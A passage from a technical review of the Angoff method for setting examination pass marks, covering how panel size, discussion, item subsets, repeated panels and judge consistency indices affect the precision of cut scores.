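| 3 points | 3 judges | 4 | 9 |
| 6 points | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| 8.5 points | 19 | 33 | 73 |

A panel of 10 to 15 judges is a sensible default when the standard deviation of their cut scores is about 6 points. The standard error would then be 2.7 points with five judges, 1.9 with ten, 1.5 with fifteen and 1.3 with twenty. Each extra judge reduces the error by less than the one before, but there is no clear point at which to stop adding judges. The default would be too few for the Korean examination, where the standard error was still 2.2 points with fifteen judges. A board that has never convened a panel does not know how much its judges' cut scores will vary, and so which row of the table applies. It can get a rough estimate by collecting independent ratings from its first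 ten judges, then recruit more if their cut scores are far apart.

### Why discussion shrinks the calculated error

The Liverpool figures appear to show that an hour of discussion reduced the number of judges needed to meet the same target from 10 to 6. This means the variance between judges fell by between a third and a half. But the calculation assumes that the judges are independent, and after a discussion they are not.

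Suppose nine judges set cut scores with a standard deviation of 6 points, so the standard error before discussion is 6 / √9 = 2 points. During the discussion, every judge moves halfway towards a common position, which reduces the standard deviation to 3 and the calculated standard error to 1. The actual variation in the cut score between panels depends on what the judges moved towards.

| Every judge moves halfway towards | Calculated standard error | Actual standard error across panels |
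|---|---|---|
| The panel's own average | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The panel's most persuasive member | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Evidence that every panel would see and read the same way | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single panel's ratings look the same in all three cases. In the first case, discussion has not moved the panel's average. A second panel's discussion would also leave its average unchanged, so the two cut scores would be as far apart as they would be without discussion. In the second case, discussion has made the cut score less stable, because one person's opinion now counts for more than half of the result. (The figure of 3.5 assumes that persuasive people are no more alike in their standards than other judges.) The calculated error describes what another panel would do only in the third case, and even then both panels would share any mistake in the evidence.

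Performance data are the most plausible source of the third kind of agreement. In a meta-analysis of Angoff variants, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2025) conclude that the modified method gives the most reliable and defensible results when it includes a reality check, in which judges compare their ratings with examinees' actual results. Seeing the same results gives two panels a reason to converge on each other that separate discussions do not. However, closer agreement within a panel after a reality check is not enough to show that performance data bring separate panels together, for the reason given in the table.

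In New South Wales, a panel of usually six to nine teachers set five cut scores each year for school examinations in English and mathematics, each marked out of 100. MacCann and Stanley calculated the standard error from the teachers' first, independent ratings and compared it with how much the final cut scores moved between 1998 and 2002. For this comparison, they converted each year's marks to the 1998 scale to remove differences in the difficulty of the papers. Because about 80,000 students took each examination and the curriculum did not change, MacCann and Stanley argued that most of the remaining movement came from the judging.

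The final cut scores moved less than the independent ratings predicted in five of ten cases and more in the other five, so there was no consistent sign that discussion had brought successive panels closer together. The highest English cut score had an observed error of 1.1 marks against a predicted 1.6, while the lowest had an observed error of 3.9 against 2.6. The typical observed error was about 3.0 marks, and the typical predicted error was about 2.3. One mathematics cut score was 30.0 in 1998 and the equivalent of 18.8 in 2001.

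This comparison is rough because five yearly values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and most of the ten differences could be due to chance. MacCann and Stanley point out that the judges were not a random sample and may have known the previous year's results and adjusted for them, which would make the panels look more alike than independent ones. The figures may also reflect some real change in the students' attainment. Even so, the results give no general support for planning a smaller panel on the grounds that the judges will discuss their ratings. An examinations board does better to base the number of judges on the spread of independent ratings and to use discussion to correct misunderstandings.

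### Errors that a larger panel leaves in place

The two progress-test panels differed in the standards they set as well as in their spread. The graduates' cut score would have failed 7 per cent of students and the item writers' would have failed 57 per cent, although the panels largely agreed about which questions were harder. A generalizability analysis of the graduates alone could not have predicted this difference, and recruiting 100 graduates would only have given a more precise estimate of the graduates' standard. The item writers' failure rate was close to the 55 per cent produced by the fixed pass mark, and the researchers considered it less credible than the graduates' rate.

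How judges express their opinions can matter as much as who they are. Brennan and Lockwood compared the Angoff method with an older one devised by Leo Nedelsky. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the answers that the weakest passing student should recognise as wrong, and the rating is the student's chance of guessing correctly among the rest (Kastrinos and Livingston, 1982, *A Study of the Reliability of Nedelsky's Method for Choosing a Passing Score*). With four options, the only possible ratings are .25, .33, .50 and 1. A judge who believes that this student has a 75 per cent chance must therefore choose between .50, which is much too low, and 1, which is much too high.

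Brennan and Lockwood concluded that this restricted scale is a serious reason to doubt the method in some contexts, and that the differences between the two procedures may matter more than their similarities. Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002) say that Nedelsky's method consistently gives the lowest cut scores. They add that this does not make those scores less accurate, because the earlier comparisons had no correct passing score to check against.

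A simpler form of the Angoff method, in which judges answer yes or no for each question, has a similar weakness. Park converted the Korean specialists' percentages into yes-or-no answers at several thresholds. Counting every rating of 50 per cent or more as a yes raised the cut score from 63.5 to 88.8 per cent. A threshold of 60 per cent gave 74.6, and 70 per cent gave 47.5. Most of the original ratings were near or above these thresholds, so a small change in the threshold switched many answers. The judges, questions and original ratings were the same in every version, yet the rise to 88.8 is more than ten times the standard error of 2.2. Judges who actually answered yes or no might not apply a fixed threshold.

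A single session also cannot isolate error due to the day of the meeting. If one judge is unusually strict that day, the analysis counts the strictness as part of that judge's severity. If something makes the whole panel strict, such as a facilitator who describes the borderline examinee too generously, every rating rises and so does the cut score. The variance components do not increase, because they measure only differences within the panel.

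In Taiwan, the error for the lowest cut score in the group with sorted items fell from 4.0 points in the first round to 1.3 in the third. In the first round, the panellists were working through all the items for the first time, and some of them reported a heavy load. Practice, fatigue, feedback and discussion all changed between the two rounds, so nobody can say how much each contributed or where the same six people would have started a month later. MacCann and Stanley thought the only valid way to measure the error for panels that confer was to put several independent teams through every stage and compare their final cut scores. They thought an examinations board might manage this once, but that it would take too much time and money to do routinely.

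## What resampled and simulated panels show about fewer items and judges

Some researchers reuse the ratings of a panel that has already met instead of convening several independent panels. They drop some of the items, recalculate the cut score and see how much it changes. Others simulate the ratings on a computer. Both methods produce thousands of cut scores at little expense, but they hold constant some things that would differ between real panels.

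### Rating part of a test

Ferdous and Plake (2005), in *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method*, compared cut scores from subsets of a test's items with the cut score from the whole test, and concluded that rating 50 per cent of the items may be enough. They wanted to spare judges the fatigue of rating a long test. The conference version, *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard Setting* (2003), describes three sets of existing ratings, two from a medical certification programme with 10 judges each and one from a certification of financial analysts with 33.

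Kara and Cetin (2020), in *Comparison of Passing Scores Determined by The Angoff Method*, did the same with a mathematics test for Turkish eighth-graders. Twenty-eight lecturers and teachers had rated 40 items, giving a cut score of 45.12 per cent. Kara and Cetin drew subsets of 12, 16, 20 and 28 items, either at random or so that each subset matched the whole test's mix of content, difficulty or both. They drew 1,000 subsets of each kind. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a subset's cut score and the full one, in percentage points.

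| Items in the subset | Random | Matched on content | Matched on difficulty | Matched on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.47 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.19 |
| 16 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| 28 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Kara and Cetin accepted a subset size if at least 95 per cent of its cut scores fell within one standard error (2.58 points) of the full cut score. Twenty items were enough when they were drawn to match the test's content, but the other three ways of drawing items needed 28.

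Matching helps because a random subset can be easier or harder than the test it represents. Suppose a 40-item test has 10 easy items that the judges rate at .8 and 30 hard ones that they rate at .4. The cut score for the full test is 50 per cent. A random half might contain 8 of the easy items and 12 of the hard ones, and its cut score would be 56 per cent. A matched half contains 5 easy and 15 hard items, so its cut score is always 50 per cent. In general, matching removes the effect of differences between groups of items and leaves only the effect of differences within each group.

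In the Turkish data, matching 20 items on content reduced the typical error modestly, from 1.51 to 1.37 points, and matching on difficulty reduced it to 1.43. Kara and Cetin point out that nearly all the items were hard, so difficulty did not separate them much. Matching on difficulty also helps only to the extent that the judges' ratings follow the measured difficulties. Matching on both properties split the 40 items into 13 groups, one with a single item, and groups that small cannot be represented in proportion.

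Matching subsets on both content and difficulty may work better when the items vary more widely. Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues (2015) used generalizability theory to analyse subsets in *Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items*. According to Kara and Cetin, they found that about 45 items gave a generalizable cut score for a test of about 100, and that matching on content and difficulty together worked best. The average cut score hardly depended on the size of the subset or how they drew it. This is expected, because random subsets give cut scores that are too high about as often as too low. An examinations board will use only one subset, so its risk depends on how widely the cut scores scatter around that average.

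Hess, Guille and colleagues used software to assemble the subsets from three medical certification examinations of about 200 items each, and concluded that the approach may be feasible.

### Why "half the items" does not carry over to other tests

The scatter of random subsets follows a simple formula. If the items' average ratings have a standard deviation s, and a board draws m items from a test of K, the typical error is

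s × √((1 − m / K) / m)

With s at about 10 points, this gives errors of 2.4, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.0 points for the four subset sizes, close to what Kara and Cetin found by resampling. The error depends mainly on the number of items in the subset, and less on the fraction of the test they make up. Half of a 40-item test gives an error of 1.6 points, but half of a 300-item test with equally varied ratings gives 0.6.

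The number of items needed also depends on how close the cut score must be to the one from the full test. Smith (2011), in *Using Stratified Item Selection to Reduce the Number of Items Rated*, calculated that rating 35 per cent of the items would reliably bring the cut score within one standard error of the full-test value, but that 65 per cent was necessary to bring it within one percentage point.

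A tolerance of one standard error is also widest when the judges disagree most, so a panel that agrees better can have to rate more items to satisfy the same rule. The Turkish judges' cut scores had a very large standard deviation of about 13.7 points. If it had been 6 points, the standard error would have been 1.1 instead of 2.58, and only about 59 per cent of the content-matched 20-item subsets would have fallen within it. Even 28-item subsets would have failed the test, with about 81 per cent falling within the tolerance.

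A fixed tolerance in percentage points avoids this problem. Park, Yim and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, divided the 360 questions of the Korean medical licensing examination into quarters with the same mix of specialties, difficulty and discrimination (how well a question separates stronger from weaker candidates). The quarters gave cut scores of 62.5, 63.1, 64.3 and 64.2 per cent, against 63.5 for the whole examination, so 90 questions would have come within about a point.

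It is less clear that the matching achieved this. The questions' average ratings had a standard deviation of 5.54 points, so by the formula above a random quarter of the questions would typically miss by 0.5 points. The matched quarters missed by 0.4 to 1.0 points, so the matching brought no visible benefit, though with only four quarters the larger misses could be due to chance.

### What a shorter session leaves out

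In all these studies the same judges produced both the subset's cut score and the full one, so the comparison excludes the largest source of error in most panels, the choice of judges. The medical lecturers described earlier show how this error combines with the error from using fewer questions. With ten lecturers and all 120 questions, the fixed-item standard error was 2.33 points. If they had rated a random 60 questions, it would have risen only to 2.47. If 20 such lecturers had rated 60 questions each, it would have fallen to 1.82, with the same total number of ratings as ten lecturers rating all 120. Where judges differ widely in severity, the best use of a shorter session is to recruit more judges.

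Resampling also assumes that judges who see half a test would rate those items the same as judges who see all of it. Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow (2010), in *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items*, tested this with real panels for the written examination that Canadian dentists must pass. They divided 35 dentists and dental teachers into two similar groups. Using the yes-or-no form of the Angoff method, one group of 18 judged all 300 questions and the other 17 judged a random 150. The final cut score was 214.1 out of 300 for the first group and 204.4 for the second, after doubling to the same scale. The higher cut score would have failed 10.5 per cent of candidates and the lower one 5.6 per cent.

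This is weak evidence that the half-test method failed. Before either group received feedback, the gap was 12.6 marks, with a standard error of about 6. Roughly two of those marks arose because the questions in the subset were slightly harder. The rest could be a chance difference between two groups of dentists, which could have occurred even if both had judged every question.

Both groups then used the bookmark method to set a second cut score for the full test. In this method, judges work through the questions in order of difficulty and mark where the borderline candidate would start to struggle. This time the half-test group's average was 2.1 marks higher than the other group's, but its median was 5 marks lower, so the half-test group was not clearly more lenient. Buckendahl and colleagues advised against relying on a subset alone for a licensing examination, where a cut score that is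 too low lets unqualified people practise.

### Simulating judges whose errors are known

With real ratings, nobody knows how far a cut score is from the right one. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, avoided this problem by simulating the judges. They set the true cut score at zero on an arbitrary scale, so a panel's cut score was also its error. The number of judges and the number of items were each set to 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 or 80, and they simulated 100 panels for each of the 49 combinations.

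The program gave every judge three attributes, drawn from normal distributions. *Accuracy* set the size of the judge's random errors, and more expert judges made smaller ones. *Stringency* moved all of a judge's ratings up or down. It depended partly on accuracy, because earlier studies had found experts more severe. Each rating was a weighted average of a random error and a stringency value, with weights that varied around an even split. *Influence* mattered only in the second round, where it determined how much weight a judge's ratings had in the panel's average, and experts tended to have more of it.

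Adding judges reduced the error, but by less as panels grew. Shulruf and colleagues recommend about 30 judges for a test of 10 items, at least 20 for 15 items or more, and at least 15 for 80 or more. *Angoff anchor statements*, a later article on how examiners define the borderline candidate, reports that Shulruf and colleagues found cut scores to be most precise with 15 judges. The abstract by Shulruf and colleagues has similar wording, but their results show only that adding judges beyond 15 to 20 improves precision very little on longer tests.

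The advice depends on how much of the simulated disagreement came from judges' stringency. A rough calculation from the published formulas gives a judge component of about 0.125 and an interaction component of about 0.625. The calculation assumes that accuracy averaged 1, although the published table lists an average of 0. An average of 0 would have made half of the judges' error sizes negative and pushed the average cut score above the true one, contrary to the reported results. The two components are still only approximate, because they imply an average error of 0.08, while Shulruf and colleagues report 0.06.

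The next table shows how many judges a shorter test would need to match the precision of 15 judges on 80 items. The last column keeps the medical lecturers' interaction component but reduces their judge component from 52.64 to 2.

| Items | Advice | Simulated variances | Medical lecturers | Lecturers of nearly equal severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 52 |
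| 10 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 75 |

For 15 items, the advice fits both the simulation and the lecturers' results. The 30 judges advised for a 10-item test are more than equal precision requires. If judges hardly differed in severity, however, a short test would need several times as many judges as a long one. The simulation's scale has no equivalent in marks, so a board cannot use the advice to work out how large its error would be with 15 judges. The simulation also doesn't cover error from the choice of items, because every simulated item had the same true value.

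### Findings that follow from the assumptions

Shulruf and colleagues conclude that the Angoff method is valid as well as reliable, because the average cut score in every combination was close to the true one. But they simulated the judges' stringency so that severe and lenient judges balanced around the true cut score, so a large enough panel was bound to get close to it. The judges on a real panel may all be too severe or all too lenient, and the simulation can't show how often that happens.

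Their advice to mix experts with non-experts has a similar basis. The simulated experts were too severe and the non-experts too lenient, so a mixture came out about right. Shulruf and colleagues accept that the advice does not apply if there is clear evidence that a panel's experts are no more severe than its other members.

The second round barely changed the average error, which rose from 0.060 to 0.0613. In that round the program only reweighted the first-round ratings, and most judges' weights stayed within about a quarter of the average. Reweighting of that size, if unrelated to judges' severity, would increase the error by about 3 per cent. No simulated judge dominated the panel, noticed a misread question or saw examinees' results. Shulruf and colleagues call a second round redundant only when judges receive no test data, and they expect such data to help.

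They also found that agreement within a panel was a poor guide to its precision. The correlation between the spread of a panel's ratings and the size of its error was .226, so spread accounted for 5.1 per cent of the variation in error. This is a reason not to choose between two similar panels by picking the more harmonious one. The result is nearly a mathematical necessity, because when panels of one size come from a single normal distribution of judges, the spread within a panel is independent of the error of its average. The simulated ratings were not quite normal, and an occasional extreme judge would increase both the spread and the error, which may account for the weak correlation.

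This result does not undermine the standard error of the cut score, because all 4,900 panels came from the same population of judges. Boards use the spread among their judges to estimate how much judges in their population differ. If some panels had come from a population whose judges differed by 3 points and others from one whose judges differed by 8, the spread would have predicted the error well.

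### Where 87 judges comes from

Shulruf and colleagues cite a much larger number from a 1991 article by Jaeger on the selection of judges. If a board draws judges at random from a large pool, it needs at least 87 to be 95 per cent sure that the error in the cut score does not exceed one item. The number can be traced back to a standard deviation S among the judges' cut scores. A 95 per cent margin is 1.96 standard errors, so

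1.96 × S / √87 = 1

S = √87 / 1.96 = 4.8 items

A spread of 4.8 items among judges is not unusual. The required number of judges is large because a margin of one item at 95 per cent means a standard error of about half an item. With the same spread, a margin of two items would need 22 judges. The usual 10 to 15 judges would give a margin of 3.0 to 2.4 items, so the two pieces of advice are consistent and differ only in the error they allow. Fewer judges are needed when the pool is small. If only 100 qualified judges existed, 47 would be enough for the one-item margin.

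One item is also a smaller share of a longer test, and judges' cut scores usually differ by more items on a longer test. The medical lecturers' cut scores had a standard deviation of 8.9 items on 120 questions, so a margin of one item would require about 300 lecturers. For the Canadian dentists who judged all 300 questions, the standard deviation before feedback was 18.6 items, so the same margin would require more than 1,300 dentists.

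## Repeating the exercise with other panels and on other days

The most direct way to learn how much a cut score would vary is to set it again, with a second panel or with the same judges on another day. Few testing programmes do this. In some studies that repeated the exercise, the panels nearly agreed, but in others differences between panels made up much of the error in the cut score.

### Several panels for the same test

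Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, analysed six standard-setting exercises with three panels each. In some exercises the panels hardly differed, but in four of the six, differences between panels accounted for a large portion of the error variance. Clauser and colleagues conclude that the variability within a single panel is best treated as a lower bound on the variability across repeats of the exercise.

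Three panels give only a rough idea of how much panels differ. If panels' cut scores follow a normal distribution, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the observed figure to six times it. The panels that agreed may therefore have done so by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four large effects. If "large" means at least half of the error variance, panels that did not really differ would produce four such effects in six exercises only about 1% of the time.

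Tannenbaum (2011), in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests*, reports closer agreement between panels for the Praxis tests, which many American states use to license teachers. For each test, the Educational Testing Service formed two comparable panels of up to 25 educators each from the same group of states. The panels met separately, often in the same week, and each made two rounds of ratings. Across 16 tests, the two panels' cut scores differed by 0.9 to 4.3 points, and by 2.6 on average.

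Tannenbaum divides each difference by two to get a standard error, because the standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, and the standard error of their average is that figure divided by √2 again. All 16 standard errors were below 2.5, a published limit for concluding that other panels would recommend comparable scores. But they apply to the average of two panels, and a state that convenes only one has a larger error. If panels' cut scores vary normally, an average difference of 2.6 points implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for one panel and 1.6 for the average of two.

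One pair of panels provides weak evidence about a test. If the true standard error of the average were exactly 2.5 points, two panels would still pass the check about two times in three. The 16 results together are better evidence that panels generally agreed than any one result is of agreement on its own test.

Norcini and Shea's *The reproducibility of standards over groups and occasions* (1992) also supports the method. Norcini and Shea found that different groups of experts set the same standard for the same test material, according to Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues' *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees or of Judges?* (2008). Such a result is more reassuring if the study could have detected a small difference. With two panels of ten, and judges whose cut scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 5 points.

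The same two panels can agree on one test and disagree on another. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, two groups of judges set consistent Angoff cut scores for a short-answer test, but one group set a higher cut score than the other for a one-best-answer test. A board therefore cannot measure a panel's severity on one test and subtract the same amount from its cut score on the next.

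Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, asked whether panels replicate each other's judgments of individual items as well as their passing scores. Two panels can set the same passing score while judging items differently. For example, if one panel expects more in algebra and the other expects more in geometry, their passing scores may match on this year's test but differ on a version with more algebra.

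### Adding panels to the error formula

The earlier formula for judges and items treats each judge as an independent draw. When judges work in panels, each judge belongs to only one, and statisticians describe the judges as nested in panels. A rating then has a further part, the panel effect, which everybody on the panel shares. If p panels of n judges each rate the same k fixed items, the average of the panels' cut scores has this error:

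error variance = panel variance / p + judge variance / (p × n) + panel-by-item variance / (p × k) + judge-by-item variance / (p × n × k)

Treating items as random adds a term equal to item variance / k. On a long test the two interactions are usually small, so the first two terms matter most. Adding judges to a panel reduces the second term but not the first.

Suppose the panel variance is 4 squared percentage points and the judge variance is 50, and ignore the interactions. One panel of 20 judges has an error variance of 4 + 50/20 = 6.5, which gives a standard error of 2.55 points. Four separate panels of five use the same number of judges but have an error variance of 4/4 + 50/20 = 3.5, which gives a standard error of 1.87 points.

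| Design | Error variance from panels | Error variance from judges | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of 5 | 4 | 10 | 3.74 |
| One panel of 20 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| One panel of 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| Two panels of 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.12 |
| Four panels of 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.87 |

A single panel of 100 judges is no more precise than two panels of 10, and no single panel can bring the error below 2 points. The usual formula would give an error of 1.58 points for the panel of 20 and 0.71 for the panel of 100.

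To estimate the panel variance, a researcher subtracts the variance due to the choice of judges from the variance of the panels' cut scores. In the example, the cut scores of panels of five should have a variance of 14. The judges account for 50/5 = 10 of this, which leaves 4 for the panels.

A board that has convened several panels can also skip the variance components and estimate the standard error directly, treating each panel's cut score as a single observation, as Hambleton suggested for groups of judges. This estimate is imprecise. With four panels, the true standard error could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the calculated one.

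The example assumes that small panels differ from each other no more than large ones do. That may be wrong, because one forceful member has more influence in a group of five than in a group of 20. Four panels of five would still keep their advantage over one panel of 20 unless the panel variance for small panels reached 16, four times that for the large panel.

### Why panels differ

Panel variance comes from anything that shifts a whole panel's judgments in the same direction. One likely source is the definition of the borderline examinee, which the Praxis studies kept constant. The first panel spent about two hours describing the minimally qualified teacher. Subgroups drafted versions, and the whole panel combined them. The second panel received this description and added examples of how a teacher might show each skill, without changing its meaning. The same researcher led both panels.

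Tannenbaum wanted to find out whether other educators would reach a similar score if they applied the same expectation. The 2.6-point average difference therefore leaves out any variation that a new description or facilitator would have added. Tests new to the market had no results yet, so the judges' only feedback between rounds was their own ratings.

Some definitions of the borderline student leave more for the panel to decide. In *Standard setting: Comparison of two methods*, George, Haque and Oyebode (2006) told judges that a borderline student has an exactly even chance of passing or failing the test. This definition omits what the student knows and relies on the pass mark that the judges are there to set. Each panel has to decide in discussion what the student knows, and two panels may decide differently.

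Judges who discuss the borderline candidate together may still imagine different candidates. In the study by Buckendahl and colleagues, 35 Canadian dentists and dental teachers held this discussion before they split into two panels. One of them later admitted to having thought of the average candidate instead of the weakest one who should pass. This mistake raises the judge variance when one judge makes it, and the panel variance when a facilitator's examples lead everybody to make it.

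Panels may also differ in whether they see the correct answers. Verheggen and colleagues asked 13 judges to answer each question themselves before they knew the key. On average, a judge rated questions they had answered correctly 9.3 points higher than those they had answered wrongly. If knowing the answer caused the whole difference, a panel that knew 80 per cent of the answers would set a cut score almost 2 points higher than one that knew 60 per cent. The true effect may be smaller, because judges are more likely to know the answers to easy questions, which deserve higher ratings anyway.

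Giving panels the same evidence might bring their cut scores closer together. Both Canadian panels saw how candidates had performed and learned how many would fail at the panel's first cut score. The gap between the panels then narrowed by about a quarter, while the standard deviation within each panel fell by about a tenth. One pair of panels is too few to show whether the data caused the narrowing.

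An influence that moves all the judges together does not show up in a single panel's figures. Asking the judges whether they are satisfied does not reveal it either. Among more than 530 Praxis judges, 88 per cent considered their panel's recommended score about right, but they were comparing it with a standard the panel had just worked out together.

### The same judges six months later

When each panel meets on a different day, differences between days are mixed up with differences between panels. Separating them requires the same judges to repeat the exercise on another day.

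Verheggen and colleagues had 13 trainee psychiatrists in the Netherlands judge 60 questions from a medical school's psychiatry examination and, six months later, another 60 from the same question bank. The researchers measured each judge's severity as the average rating for questions the judge had answered correctly. Mean severity was 55.7 per cent the first time and 53.7 per cent the second. Neither mean is a cut score, because a cut score would also include ratings for the questions that the judges got wrong.

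Individual judges changed much more than the mean did. They moved by an average of 8 points, up or down, and five moved by more than 12. One fell from 57.9 to 39.3, while another rose from 56.3 to 69.3. These changes largely cancelled out, so the mean fell by only 2 points. That fall has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4.

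Verheggen and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in severity came from lasting differences between judges. The between-judge variance was 135.1 and the within-judge variance was 48.6, so lasting differences accounted for a share of 0.74. One very lenient judge raised this share considerably, averaging 26.7 and then 21.5 when nobody else fell below 35. Without this judge, the published variances give a share of only 0.52. Verheggen and colleagues had no reason to think the judge had misunderstood the task, and kept the ratings.

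These variances also show why repeating the exercise with the same judges is an easier test than repeating it with new ones. If the same 13 judges return, only the within-judge variance can change their average, and the standard error of the severity measure is √(48.6 / 13) = 1.9 points. With 13 new judges, both variances contribute, and the standard error is √(183.7 / 13) = 3.8 points. Part of the within-judge variance may be due to the new questions rather than the new date.

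In a study by George and colleagues, seven psychiatrists rated a 50-question paper for fourth-year medical students in Birmingham, England, and set a cut score of 58.17 per cent. Six months later, five psychiatrists, only three of them from the original seven, rated the same paper after an introduction by the same senior examiner. For each of these three, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was between 0.59 and 0.74. George and colleagues call this moderate and contrast it with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 in a study by Wayne and colleagues.

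Repeating the same questions removes one source of variation, but judges who remember their earlier ratings may repeat them, which raises the correlation. Using new questions, as the Dutch study did, avoids the memory problem but mixes the effect of time with the effect of the questions. In Birmingham, the judges also changed, so any difference between the cut scores of the seven and the five could have come from the four who left, the two who joined, or a change of mind among the three who stayed.

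### Why a high correlation can accompany a different cut score

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not whether one set is higher overall. Judge A, from the invented panel of three, gave four items ratings that summed to 2.6. Here are two ways a second sitting might go.

| Sitting | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum | Correlation with first sitting |
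|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .8 | .6 | .5 | .7 | 2.6 | |
| Second, all ratings higher | .9 | .7 | .6 | .8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Second, items in another order | .6 | .8 | .7 | .5 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first repeat the correlation is perfect, but the judge's cut score rises from 65 to 75 per cent of the maximum. In the second, the judge largely reverses the order of difficulty but arrives at the same cut score as before. The Birmingham correlations therefore show that the three judges broadly kept their view of which questions were harder, but they cannot show whether the pass mark moved.

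The same applies to correlations between judges' severities on two occasions. If every judge becomes 10 points stricter, the differences between judges don't change, so the correlation is still 1. The 0.74 in the Dutch study is a little different, because its within-judge variance includes any general shift as well as individual changes. A general shift would have lowered the figure, but readers could not have distinguished it from individual changes using the figure alone. To show how stable the pass mark is, a retest has to report both cut scores and the standard error of the difference between them.

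### Random and deliberate changes

Two cut scores can differ for reasons other than error. If a licensing board decides that beginners now need to know more, a panel that applies the new definition should set a higher cut score. A difference counts as random error only if both panels were trying to apply the same standard for the same purpose.

State boards of education often change a panel's recommendation before adopting it. For 37 Praxis tests with single-state panels, the 13 states involved moved the passing score by about 5 scaled points on average. For 10 tests with multistate panels, the 26 states involved moved it by about 1 point. These adjustments are policy decisions, and adding them to the panel variance would make the judges look less reliable than they were. But they affect candidates, who may pass in one state and fail in another with the same score.

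Judges' standard can change systematically without anyone deciding to change it. By the second sitting, the Dutch trainees had six more months of experience in psychiatry, and may have come to see the subject as easier or to expect more of students. If their standard had changed for that reason, repeating the exercise with other trainees at the same stages would have produced the same change.

To distinguish a deliberate change in the cut score from other variation, a board can write down its definition of the borderline examinee and give later panels the same text, as the Praxis studies did within each pair. When it adopts a new definition, it can randomly assign judges to panels that use either the old text or the new one at the same time. It needs enough panels to detect the difference. With the variances in the invented example and one panel of 20 for each definition, the difference between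 the two cut scores has a standard error of √(6.5 + 6.5) = 3.6 points, so an intended rise of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Dividing each group of 20 judges into four panels of five lowers the standard error to 2.6 points.

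## Checking one judge against measured item difficulty

Repeating a panel shows how much its cut score changes, but not whether a particular judge understood the items. A judge who ranks the items in exactly the reverse order of difficulty, like the hypothetical Judge D, can go unnoticed unless someone compares the judge's rating of each item with examinees' results on it.

Comparing a judge's ratings directly with test results can mislead, because the results come from all examinees while the ratings concern only borderline ones. If 80 per cent of a class answers an item correctly and a judge rates it .60, the judge may well be right. In the early 1980s Wim van der Linden got round this problem by estimating how often examinees at the judge's own borderline would answer each item correctly. Kaftandjieva (2010), in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*,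 credits him with introducing the term intrajudge consistency.

### The examinee implied by a judge's total

The method relies on an item response model, which gives the probability p that an examinee of a given ability answers a given item correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability depends only on the difference between the examinee's ability θ (theta) and the item's difficulty b:

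p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An examinee whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the examinee's ability is one unit higher, and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the right and wrong answers.

The three-parameter model adds two properties of the item. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance that a very weak examinee succeeds by guessing:

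p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The probabilities for all the items add up to the expected score of an examinee with that ability. For five items with Rasch difficulties of 0.85, 0.20, −0.41, −1.10 and −2.20, the expected score is 2.0 at an ability of −1, 3.0 at 0 and 3.9 at 1. The expected score always rises with ability, so each total matches only one ability.

Van der Linden's method reverses this calculation. A judge whose five ratings add up to 3.0 has in effect described an examinee with an ability of 0. The model gives that examinee success probabilities of .30, .45, .60, .75 and .90, which are the ratings a perfectly consistent judge with the same cut score would give. A more severe judge with a total of 3.9 would be compared with a higher set, from .54 to .96, so the method does not penalise severity.

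### The error of specification and the index of consistency

*A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies* (van der Linden, 1981) describes judges who "misspecify" the borderline student's chances of answering correctly because they do not properly account for the items' properties. The error of specification, E, is the average absolute difference between a judge's ratings and the latent trait model's probabilities.

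The size of E is hard to interpret alone, because the largest possible gap varies from item to item. If p is .90, a rating of 0 misses by .90. If p is .45, the worst possible rating is 1, which misses by .55. The largest gap is always the greater of p and 1 − p, and averaging it over the items gives M. The index of consistency is

C = 1 − E / M

A value of 1 means every rating matches the model. For the five items, M is (.70 + .55 + .60 + .75 + .90) / 5 = .70. The table applies the formula to three invented judges.

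| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability | .30 | .45 | .60 | .75 | .90 | 3.0 | | |
| Consistent judge | .35 | .45 | .55 | .80 | .85 | 3.0 | .04 | .94 |
| Constant judge | .60 | .60 | .60 | .60 | .60 | 3.0 | .18 | .74 |
| Reversed judge | .90 | .75 | .60 | .45 | .30 | 3.0 | .36 | .49 |

All three judges set the same cut score, so their differences do not affect who passes this test, but they would on a test with other items. If next year's test consisted of items like the two hardest here, the cut score would be 40 per cent from the consistent judge's ratings, 60 per cent from the constant judge's and 82.5 per cent from the reversed judge's. The model's figure for the same borderline examinee is 37.5 per cent.

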